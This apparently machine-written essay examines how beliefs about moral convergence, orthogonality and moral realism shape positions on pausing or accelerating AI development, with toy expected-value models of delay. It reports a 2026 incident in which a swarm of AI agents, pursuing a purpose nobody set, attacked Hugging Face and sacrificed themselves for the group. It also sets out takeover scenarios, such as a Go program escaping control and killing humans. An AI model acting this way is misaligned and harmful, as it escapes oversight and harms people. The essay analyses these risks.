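# How beliefs about moral convergence shape views on the pace of AI development

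## The positions on speed and the moral beliefs behind them

Moral convergence is the tendency of different minds to arrive at the same moral views as they learn and reflect. Philosophers have long argued over whether humans converge in this way. The question now matters in practice because several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and nobody can say with confidence what such systems would value. Someone who expects intelligence to bring good values with it has one less reason to worry about rapid development, while the belief that good values are rare and easy to miss is a reason to slow down. People who disagree about the pace of AI development therefore often disagree about ethics too, though they do not always say so.

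### Positions on speed

The debate over the pace of AI development became much more intense in 2026. By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to back an international framework capable of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the heads of the largest companies publicly took sides.

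Acceleration is the position that developers should build advanced AI as fast as possible, or at least faster than they do now. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, finds this position behind the pitch that Elon Musk's company SpaceX made to investors that year. By her account, the reasoning is that a superintelligent system could solve all of humanity's problems, so building one quickly, with whatever resources it takes, is a moral imperative. Maréchal is hostile to these beliefs and regards them as cult-like, but the argument she describes does center on a moral claim. Yet Musk himself supported a slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated*, reports that he said "Dario is right" about the leading slowdown plan.

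The executives who opposed a coordinated slowdown do not clearly favor acceleration either, since they want companies to set their own pace, which need not be the fastest possible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safety requires. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces make new laws unnecessary.

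A pause would stop work on more capable AI, for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Miotti (2026) argues for a stricter version in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, saying that governments should prohibit superintelligence now, without "waiting for another warning shot". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) states the expectation behind such demands, which is that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe".

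Under careful development, companies keep building AI at a speed that depends on evidence of safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, sets out a detailed plan of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek what coordination they can with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI has taken much the same view, that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

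A pause differs from careful development mainly in its default. A pause stops work until someone has shown that it is safe to resume, whereas careful development continues as long as the evidence permits. If the standard of evidence is strict enough, the two can have the same result, and OpenAI's head of global affairs has written of determining when development should "slow or stop". A person's general enthusiasm for technology doesn't determine their position on speed. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) recommends pacing under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

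### Moral truth and moral motive

Arguments about what an AI would value rely a good deal on two old philosophical distinctions. Suppose Anna finds a wallet in the street containing four hundred euros and the owner's address, and judges that it would be wrong to keep it.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If keeping the wallet is wrong, it would still be wrong even if Anna, the owner and everyone else came to approve of it. Antirealists deny this. Expressivists think Anna's judgement expresses an attitude and doesn't describe anything. Constructivists, who are usually also classed as antirealists, think it holds only relative to standards that people construct. Error theorists think all such judgements are false.

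A separate question is whether the judgement must motivate Anna. Internalists hold that anyone who judges an act wrong must have some motive to avoid it. They accept that Anna's need for money may outweigh that motive, but if she has no such motive at all, they say she has not really made the judgement. Externalists hold that she could sincerely judge that keeping the wallet is wrong and not care at all. On their view, if she returns it, her motive comes from something else, such as a wish to be a decent person or a fear of the police.

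Views on these distinctions can be combined in different ways, and the combination that matters most for AI is realism with externalism. Someone who holds both can grant that a superintelligent system would know every moral truth and still expect it to ignore those truths.

Philosophers are divided on both moral realism and moral motivation. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62.1% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26.1% towards antirealism. On moral motivation, 41.0% favoured internalism and 39.3% externalism, while 356 respondents skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough to answer. Realists also disagree about the nature of moral facts. Among the 1,024 respondents to a more detailed question, 32% favoured naturalist realism, the view that moral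 facts belong to the natural world, and 27% favoured non-naturalism, the view that they do not. Another 21% favoured constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory.

The respondents were all philosophers, working largely in English, and fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey. The results cannot show that realism is true, but they make it hard to base a policy on the confident assumption that realism and internalism are both correct.

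### What people mean by moral convergence

People use the phrase "moral convergence" in answering at least three questions, which differ in whose minds they are about.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether people would agree if they reflected long and well enough. It focuses on a demanding form of such agreement, WAM-convergence, in which most people with power come to see what is good and want to pursue it. Forethought accepts that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but regards this as weak evidence that they would converge. Such goods are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them can hide disagreement about purposes. For example, a hedonist and someone who thinks that wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences will both fund a hospital. But if they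 could redesign lives from the ground up, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the other might think such a life worse than an ordinary one. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles.

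The PhilPapers figures partly fit this picture. Philosophers have reflected on ethics more than most people, and a clear majority are moral realists, yet they split three ways over basic moral theory: 37% endorse virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, with some endorsing more than one. They agree much more on some concrete questions. Among those who answered, 82% thought first-trimester abortion permissible and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. A single survey can't show whether further reflection would narrow or widen the disagreement over theory.

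Observation can partly answer whether trained AI systems come to share values. Even clear evidence that they do would be hard to interpret, because the leading systems learn from much the same human writing and their makers train them by similar methods, so agreement among them might only reflect their similar training. They might also agree on something bad. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, pursuing a common purpose that nobody had set them, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, the agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", going after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the success of the group.

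People who deny that every sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same morality, whatever its origin, usually appeal to the orthogonality thesis. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) states the thesis as the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with arbitrarily high levels of intelligence. Evidence from humans and from systems trained on human writing helps less with this question, because both share a history that an arbitrary mind would lack.

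Moral convergence can occur in one group of minds but not another. Humans might all agree after reflection because they share an evolved capacity for sympathy and a need to live in groups, in which case a mind with neither might never come to agree with them. AI systems might share values because a handful of companies trained them in similar ways, while people continue to disagree. Convergence among all intelligent minds would come closest to implying convergence among both humans and AI systems, but it would apply only to minds that are intelligent enough and have reflected enough. Present-day people and AI systems may fall short on both counts.

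Realism alone gives no reason to expect this agreement, because it is a claim about what is true, and a truth can exist without anyone finding it. Julius Caesar had some exact number of hairs on his head when he died, but no amount of reflection will lead historians to agree on it. A realist who expects convergence must also assume that minds of the relevant kind can discover moral truths, and one who expects good behaviour as well must assume that these minds will be motivated by what they discover. Externalists deny that moral discovery must motivate, and even internalists claim only that it provides some motive, which other motives may outweigh.

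Agreement does not prove moral realism either. An antirealist can expect people to agree widely because they have similar needs and live under similar pressures. Forethought offers several such explanations for the spread of liberal values: a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way, a post-industrial economy in which societies with these values do better, or the advantages of conformity in a world connected by trade. If one of these is right, the agreement would not show that liberal values are correct, and it might end once human labour loses its economic value.

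### Four beliefs about values

Four beliefs recur in arguments about speed. Convergent benevolence is the belief that sufficiently intelligent systems will come to hold good values without any special effort to instill them. People who hold this belief expect all intelligent minds, or at least the AI systems that people are likely to build, to converge on the same values, and they expect those values to be good.

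Value fragility is the belief that if slightly wrong values prevailed, the future would lose most of its worth. Häggström combines it with the orthogonality thesis and the point that only a tiny fraction of possible values give human welfare any priority. He concludes that developers must take extreme care over what an AI values.

Successionism is the belief that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity in control of the future. A successionist may expect these AIs to share the best human values, or may think that quite different values would also be acceptable.

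Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is correct, or whether any is, and taking that into account when deciding. A morally uncertain person can give some probability to each of the other beliefs.

People tend to draw a definite position on speed from each belief, and in every case they need a further premise to get there.

| Belief | Claim about how values arise | Position on speed usually drawn from it | Extra premise needed |
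|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent benevolence | Good values come with sufficient intelligence | Acceleration | AI systems become good before they can do lasting harm, and their moral views move them to act |
| Value fragility | None by itself; its holders usually add that training will miss a narrow target unless developers take great care | Pause | People would use the time to get better at hitting the target, and the halt would hold |
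| Successionism | Minds other than human ones can come to have values that make a future worth having | Acceleration | The systems that developers could build soonest would be worthy successors, and waiting would not improve them enough to justify the delay |
| Moral uncertainty | Nobody yet knows which values are right or whether minds will converge on them | Careful development | Going more slowly brings moral knowledge or keeps options open, at an acceptable cost |

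Most of the extra premises are not about morality. Whether a halt would hold depends on governments and rival companies. Whether extra time would help depends on the state of research, as Amodei's change of mind shows. He thinks proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He likens this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The moral target had not narrowed in the meantime, but his estimate of what researchers could do with the time had changed.

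Some people take positions on speed without expressing any belief about moral convergence. Among the executives whose statements Huamani collected, Zuckerberg appeals to legal liability, Huang to the market, and Altman to the value of safety measures that take time. Satya Nadella of Microsoft comes closest to discussing values when he says that AI is not worth pursuing unless it is "helping humanity and under human control".

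A person can hold a moral belief and a position on the speed of AI development without the belief supporting the position. One can test this by assuming the belief is true and checking whether the position follows. If it does, the argument about speed is an argument about ethics, and evidence about how values arise should settle much of it. If it does not, the position depends on some other premise and could be mistaken even if the belief is true.

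## How a belief about convergence enters a decision about speed

Someone who believes in convergent benevolence will usually want advanced AI sooner than someone who does not. How much sooner depends on factors such as what is lost in a year of delay and what researchers can do in that time. A small model shows how these factors combine. It treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single launch, after which the AI's values determine how the future goes. The numbers are only illustrative.

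### A simple model of delay

Let c be the credence, or degree of belief, that AI values will turn out good whatever developers do. If they will not, a good outcome depends on alignment work, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Let s(T) be the chance that this work succeeds if launch comes after T years. A future run on good values is worth G, and any other future is worth B. Each year of delay costs d, because people go without the cures and other benefits that AI would have brought. The expected value of launching after T years is then

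cG + (1 − c)[s(T)G + (1 − s(T))B] − dT

An extra year raises the chance that alignment succeeds by some amount, s′. The improvement matters only if convergence is false, and it is worth the difference between a good future and the alternative. So one more year pays when

(1 − c) × s′ × (G − B) > d

Suppose a good future is worth 100 and any other is worth 0, each year of work adds two percentage points to the chance of success (s′ = 0.02), and each year of delay loses 0.1. If convergence is certainly false, an extra year of work is worth 2, twenty times the loss from delay. For someone who thinks convergence is as likely as not, the extra year is worth 1, still ten times the loss. Accelerating is better only if one's credence in convergence is above 0.95.

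To be 95% sure of all three of the following claims, a person must be about 98% sure of each, given the others: AI systems will discover what is good, the discovery will move them to act, and both will happen before the systems do lasting harm.

The current chance of success, s, does not appear in the condition. If Anna thinks alignment has a 10% chance of succeeding and Ben thinks it has a 60% chance, but both expect another year to add two percentage points to that chance, they should agree about whether to wait that year. Arguments about AI often focus on the probability of catastrophe, but that probability alone is not enough to decide whether to wait. It does limit how much waiting could achieve, since someone who already puts the chance of success at 98% can gain at most two points.

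The threshold moves a good deal when the other assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Value of one more year if convergence is false | Credence in convergence above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.95 |
| B = −100 (the alternative is as bad as a good future is good) | 4 | 0.975 |
| B = 90 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B = 95 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s′ = 0.0005 | 0.05 | Waiting never pays |

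Raising B to 95 gives the successionist case, in which a future run on an AI's own unintended values would be nearly as good as the best one. Someone who believes this has no reason to wait, even if convergence is certainly false. Successionists therefore need to argue that B is high, but they can do so without assuming convergence.

The last row describes a pessimist about alignment, who thinks a year of work adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success. Ten years of work would then add half a point, worth at most 0.5, while the delay would reduce the expected value by 1. This person has no case for a short pause, but may have a strong case for not building at all. Suppose never building is worth 50, convergence has a 10% chance of being true, and alignment has a 5% chance of succeeding if convergence is false. Launching is then worth only 14.5. A pessimist might still support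 a pause as a first step towards a ban, but could not justify it by the research it would allow.

A constant s′ is unrealistic over long periods, because researchers will probably make the easiest improvements first. If s′ starts at 0.02 and shrinks by about 4% a year, the best delay is about 75 years for someone certain that convergence is false, 58 years at a credence of 0.5 in convergence, 17 years at 0.9 and none at 0.95. The delays are long because the assumed loss from each year of delay is so small. Over most of the range, a stronger belief in convergence shortens the best delay but doesn't eliminate it.

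### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also help by revealing whether convergence is true. Suppose the credence in convergence is 0.5. Launching has a value of 100 if convergence is true and 30 if it is false, and never building has a value of 50. Waiting ten years reduces the value by 1 in total and reveals whether convergence is true.

Launching now has an expected value of 65, which beats never building. But someone who waits can launch if the news is good and refrain if it is bad. Waiting therefore yields 100 or 50 with equal probability, an average of 75, or 74 after subtracting the loss from the delay. Waiting is better even though alignment research has achieved nothing in the meantime. With these payoffs, it is the best choice at any credence in convergence between 0.02 and 0.95, so two people who disagree sharply about convergence could both support it.

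The argument assumes that a discouraging result would stop the launch. If companies are going to launch in ten years whatever they learn, waiting is worth 64, slightly less than launching now. The argument also assumes that the evidence is reliable. If it is right only 70% of the time, launching after a discouraging result would still be worth 51, slightly more than never building, so the result would not change the decision and waiting would achieve nothing. Waiting is better than launching now only if the evidence is right at least about three-quarters of the time. Agreement among today's similarly trained AI systems may not predict the behavior of a far more capable one that reliably.

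Economists study similar choices in real options theory. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, summarises the standard result: a firm facing an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally want more than a positive expected return before it commits. The paper also distinguishes waiting, which keeps a firm's options open but builds no capability within the firm, from running a pilot, which teaches the firm about its own situation. For AI values, the equivalent of a pilot might be to train and study systems that are too weak to do lasting damage. A full stop would rule out some of these experiments, so the people who most want to learn whether convergence is true may prefer careful development to a pause. These experiments only count as pilots, however, if developers can still withdraw the system afterwards.

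### "Astronomical Waste" and the cost of a year

The assumed loss of 0.1 a year was arbitrary. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), is the classic attempt to weigh delay against risk. It starts with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation that used their energy for computing could run about 10^42 operations per second per star, while simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10^17. On these figures, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster would lose about 10^38 potential human lives, or 10^29 every second. Even counting only biological humans, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

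Bostrom then argues that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so extinction would forfeit far more than a delay would. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, not the loss from expanding late.

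In the model, a percentage point of risk is worth 1 when G is 100 and B is 0, so by Bostrom's exchange rate a year's delay loses no more than one ten-millionth of that. Acceleration would then be justified only with a credence in convergence above 0.99999995. The pessimist who expects a year of alignment work to reduce risk by a twentieth of a percentage point should now wait, and so should the successionist who puts B at 95, unless either is almost certain of convergence. Both of their arguments against a short delay assumed that the loss from a year's delay was noticeable. A successionist who accepts Bostrom's exchange rate and still wants speed has to think that the alternative future is practically as good as the best one, or better.

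Some people have reason to reject the exchange rate, because Bostrom assumes that value adds up across people and that future lives count about as much as present ones. He thinks the conclusion would survive some weakening of both assumptions. He also considers a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Speed matters much more on that view, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this view and finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch.

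The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much is at stake. Harris reports in *Summary* that Thorstad reaches a surprising conclusion: the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. For example, if humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about four more centuries, and removing one percentage point of this century's risk would add only about five years. Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on the danger eventually becoming very small. A well-aligned AI might make it that small by protecting people from other threats, but then the value of caution depends partly on optimism about what AI can do.

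Discounting the future does not necessarily justify dismissing caution either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if the planner discounts the future only slightly and AI would bring fast growth.

### Published models of deployment risk

Several writers have put numbers on the choice. A LessWrong post, *pausing ai is positive expected value*, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100. It assumes that the 66-year wait loses 1% of the value of a good outcome. In the terms used above, each year of waiting adds about 0.3 points to the chance of success and loses about 0.015, so waiting is better unless the credence in convergence exceeds about 0.95. The author says that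 no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the conclusion. But a commenter objects that a universe full of AIs with strange goals might have a good deal of value, and the author concedes that anyone who thinks so can use the same formula to argue for rushing, so the calculation does little to settle a disagreement about B.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats delay as a source of risk too, because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers. He guesses that superintelligent AI launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. He concludes that delay reduces total risk as long as a year without superintelligence adds less than about one percentage point of risk from other sources. Natural hazards such as asteroids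 and supervolcanoes add roughly 0.0001% a year, though dangers from other new technologies are harder to dismiss. Even a credence in convergence of 0.5, which would halve the benefit of alignment work, would leave that benefit thousands of times larger than the risk from natural hazards.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, replaces the single launch with a gradual one. He models the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some of the danger comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and this builds up month by month. The rest comes from each advance to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast. A pause suspends the danger from advancing but not the danger from the models already running. An extra month of pause pays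 when

m × A > w

where A is the danger still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month.

Gan takes his main figures from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that offers them only as an example. In that example, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months, and about 40% if regulators cap the risk each company may take. Gan represents the safer path as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. On that assumption, a month's pause at the beginning removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. By about month 16, it adds more than it removes, because the current model has become dangerous and little development remains. If safety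 research yields nothing, a pause at any point only adds danger.

Gan derives the 8.3% from the assumption that risk would fall to 40%, so the figure is not evidence that a pause would work. He also stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But his model shows why the timing of a pause matters as well as its length.

Gan has no term for moral convergence, and adding one would not by itself change the answer. If AI values came out good by themselves, a pause would have no danger to remove, and keeping the current model running would create none. Including a probability c of convergence therefore multiplies both sides of the condition by 1 − c, which leaves the answer the same. A belief in convergence matters once the comparison includes losses that people bear even when AI is safe. For example, Gan estimates that a company's customers would lose 13% of the value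 of five years of AI services if it spent a year on safety research alone, then resumed development at the original pace and put all its spare computing power into safety. The more likely convergence is, the harder that loss is to justify.

### Rivals, other dangers and power during a delay

The simple model assumes that whoever does the calculation also chooses the launch date, but a single company or country doesn't have that control. Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of launching first during a year's delay, and its chance of aligning its system is ten points lower than the leader's would have been by then. That risk lowers the average chance of alignment by two points, which cancels the two points gained from the extra year. Credence in convergence doesn't change this balance, because careful and careless developers get equally good results if AI values turn out good anyway. So someone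 confident of convergence has little reason to fear that a careless rival will build an AI with bad values. People who argue for speed by citing both convergence and the danger of a careless rival are relying on claims that weaken each other.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. Similarly, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. In this model, if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes, and if trust is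 also low enough, they always do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching human-level AI has negative expected value for them.

Fear of rivals also limits how long a delay can last, and Gan shows that this limit can conflict with a cap on risk. In his example, safety research must cut the danger of the final model about 57-fold to meet the cap. That takes at least 17 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, and development can take at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the time limit.

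Other dangers make waiting less worthwhile. With the original numbers, and with both convergence and successful alignment at 50%, launching now is worth 75. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything to war or an engineered pandemic would raise the expected loss from a year's delay by 0.75, to 0.85, still just below the gain of 1. At 1.2% a year, the loss would cancel the gain. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that if the present level of technology carries any constant risk, a civilisation that stays there forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe, so moving quickly to a safer level can reduce the total risk. The 2025 version concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

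Their argument is about technology in general, however, and works best for dangers that build up over time. If the main danger comes from taking a particular step, such as launching a superintelligence, taking it sooner does not by itself make it safer. The argument does count against treating "never build" as a secure 50, because a world without advanced AI would still face other risks every year.

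Finally, somebody has to enforce a delay, and they will hold power while it lasts. AI Futures Project prefers rules based on expert assessments of each company's risk, but acknowledges that a malicious government could abuse such rules more easily than limits on computing power that apply equally to every company. The simple model keeps G fixed, but a government or company that used a pause to entrench itself might later direct even a well-aligned AI towards its own ends. If that possibility lowered the value of a good future by one point for each year of delay, it would count against delay as much as a 1% yearly risk of losing everything. Believers in convergent benevolence can discount this worry only if they expect a good AI to refuse bad orders.

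## Whether greater intelligence brings good values, and whether speed would then be right

In the simple model, a year of delay loses a thousandth of a good future's value, and launching immediately is right only for someone more than 95% sure that AI values will be good whatever developers do. Few people defend a figure that high, but many think intelligence and goodness are connected, and they explain the connection in three main ways.

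1. Rational insight: some moral claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent system would discover them, and the discovery would move it to act on them.
2. Cooperation: agents that treat others well gain partners and avoid making enemies, so in the long run benevolent agents hold the power.
3. Learning from people: developers train AI systems on human writing, which is full of moral judgement, so the systems absorb human morality along with everything else.

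These arguments apply to different kinds of minds. If rational insight leads to good values, every sufficiently intelligent system would acquire them. The argument from cooperation applies only to agents that have to deal with others, and the argument from learning from people applies only to systems trained on human material.

### Moral truth and the orthogonality thesis

An online essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues for rational insight with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt as much as any other. The essay argues that a fully rational person would give up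 this preference. It applies the same reasoning to a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If such a system became far more intelligent than any human, the essay argues, it would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and it would change its goal.

Kant held that more rational beings see more clearly what is moral and are better motivated to do it, while Hume denied this (Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). If Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, rapid growth in machine intelligence should bring rapid growth in machine morality. AI systems would also become harder to control, because a system that can reject irrational values might reject the ones its makers gave it.

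Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the classic defence of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not determine an agent's final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

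Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. If he was right, discovering a moral truth could not by itself give an AI a new goal. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view. Even if a moral belief could motivate an AI, stronger desires might override it, or the AI might be extremely intelligent and still never form that belief.

Bostrom makes a similar point about moral realism. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them, because understanding them might take some faculty other than skill at planning. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care what happens to him on Tuesdays, could still plan brilliantly to get what he wants. His preference may be irrational, but it does not make him unintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

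The essay's author answers that skill at planning is only one part of a general ability to reason. An AI capable of taking over the world would know calculus, and would know that there are no married bachelors. It could not learn either simply by observing nature, so the author sees no reason why it could not learn moral facts too. A commenter replies with an example from geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate seemed too obvious to question until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A mind that started from different moral axioms might build an equally consistent morality that people would consider evil. A moral realist can say that only one of these moralities is true, but would then have to explain how a mind that started from the wrong axioms could find that out.

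Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more general objection in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). A mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument means moving from one state to another. However good a moral argument is, for any mind that would change its goals in response, one can describe another that would take in the same argument and keep its goals. Yudkowsky concludes that being right is different from being able to persuade every possible mind, not that nothing is right or wrong.

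His objection applies to logic too, since one can describe a mind that accepts "if A then B", accepts A, and refuses to accept B. Such a mind would fail at almost everything, though, so nobody expects a superintelligence to reason that way. Defenders of rational insight need to show that ignoring morality would be a similar handicap. This claim is much harder to believe, because indifference to suffering does not seem to make anyone worse at chemistry or computer programming.

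Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky shows that bad values are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly infer that hostile AI is probable from the mere possibility of an intelligent AI with bad goals, and so may give AI work too high a priority. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, and he notes that it does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Developers will build only a few of the possible minds, and they may find some combinations of intelligence and goals much easier to build than others.

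### Evidence from intelligent people

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can no longer see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. Some evidence does link intelligence with good behaviour in people. *Intelligence predicts charitable giving and voting in massive Swedish study* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of Swedish administrative records in which people with higher general intelligence were more likely to give to charity, vote and buy environmentally friendly cars.

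Whether intelligence brings good traits seems to depend partly on upbringing. *Intelligence makes people more trusting* (Petrova, 2026) reports that more intelligent people tend to trust others more, but that economic or family hardship in childhood cuts this link roughly in half. If a difficult childhood can weaken the link that much in humans, it might not hold at all for an AI that never had a childhood or a family.

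Another of the essay's commenters suggests that knowledge improves people because most of them already have some moral goals, which knowledge helps them achieve. A child who learns that theft really hurts its victims may stop stealing because the child already cares about other people, whereas a psychopath could learn the same fact and carry on. The essay's author replies that even intelligent psychopaths care about their own suffering, but that seeing why other people's suffering matters too requires a difficult argument of Parfit's, that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. The author adds that people who accept the argument may be too weak-willed to act on it. But if even very intelligent humans are not rational enough to test the theory, their good behaviour is not much evidence for it either.

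### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for extinction risk from AI relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, called the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but in different senses of the word. In their view, to escape human control an AI would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. They think the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

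Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to work out which goals matter as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect such a program to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon reply that a program that can think so far beyond the board should also be able to consider whether some things are more important than winning at Go. If it is too narrow to do that, they see no reason to think it could take over the world, though they accept that a purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage.

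Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but would not necessarily conclude that it would. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the claim is false, and greater intelligence makes the program less likely to believe it, as with other false claims. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the program can agree with the claim and still have no reason to care.

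Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and by that standard changing its goal would almost always be a mistake. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) mentions a popular view that rationality requires being unwilling to change one's desires, since an agent whose motives change will stop pursuing its present goals.

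Häggström's reply shows that both premises can use the same meaning of intelligence. An AI that was extremely good at reaching its goals could escape control and keep a terrible goal. But he describes an agent with a single fixed goal, which governs even its decisions about what goals to have. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a brilliant AI could not rise above paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That may be true by definition, but it does not tell us whether developers will build agents of this kind. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they are unsure what those goals are. A system that learned from human writing might also be unsure of its goals.

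Häggström admits that his defence would fail if three claims were all true: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act accordingly. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. He also discusses the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that AI goals might drift towards one of several end points. If so, developers would have less freedom to choose an AI's final values but would still have to make sure its goals began close enough to a good end point.

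The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about the nature of intelligence in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and repeated his view that most scenarios of AI doom, including the paperclip maximiser, are preposterous. He objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to humans and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

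In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he needs "intelligence" only in the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He added that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, that psychologists have found something similar in rats, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

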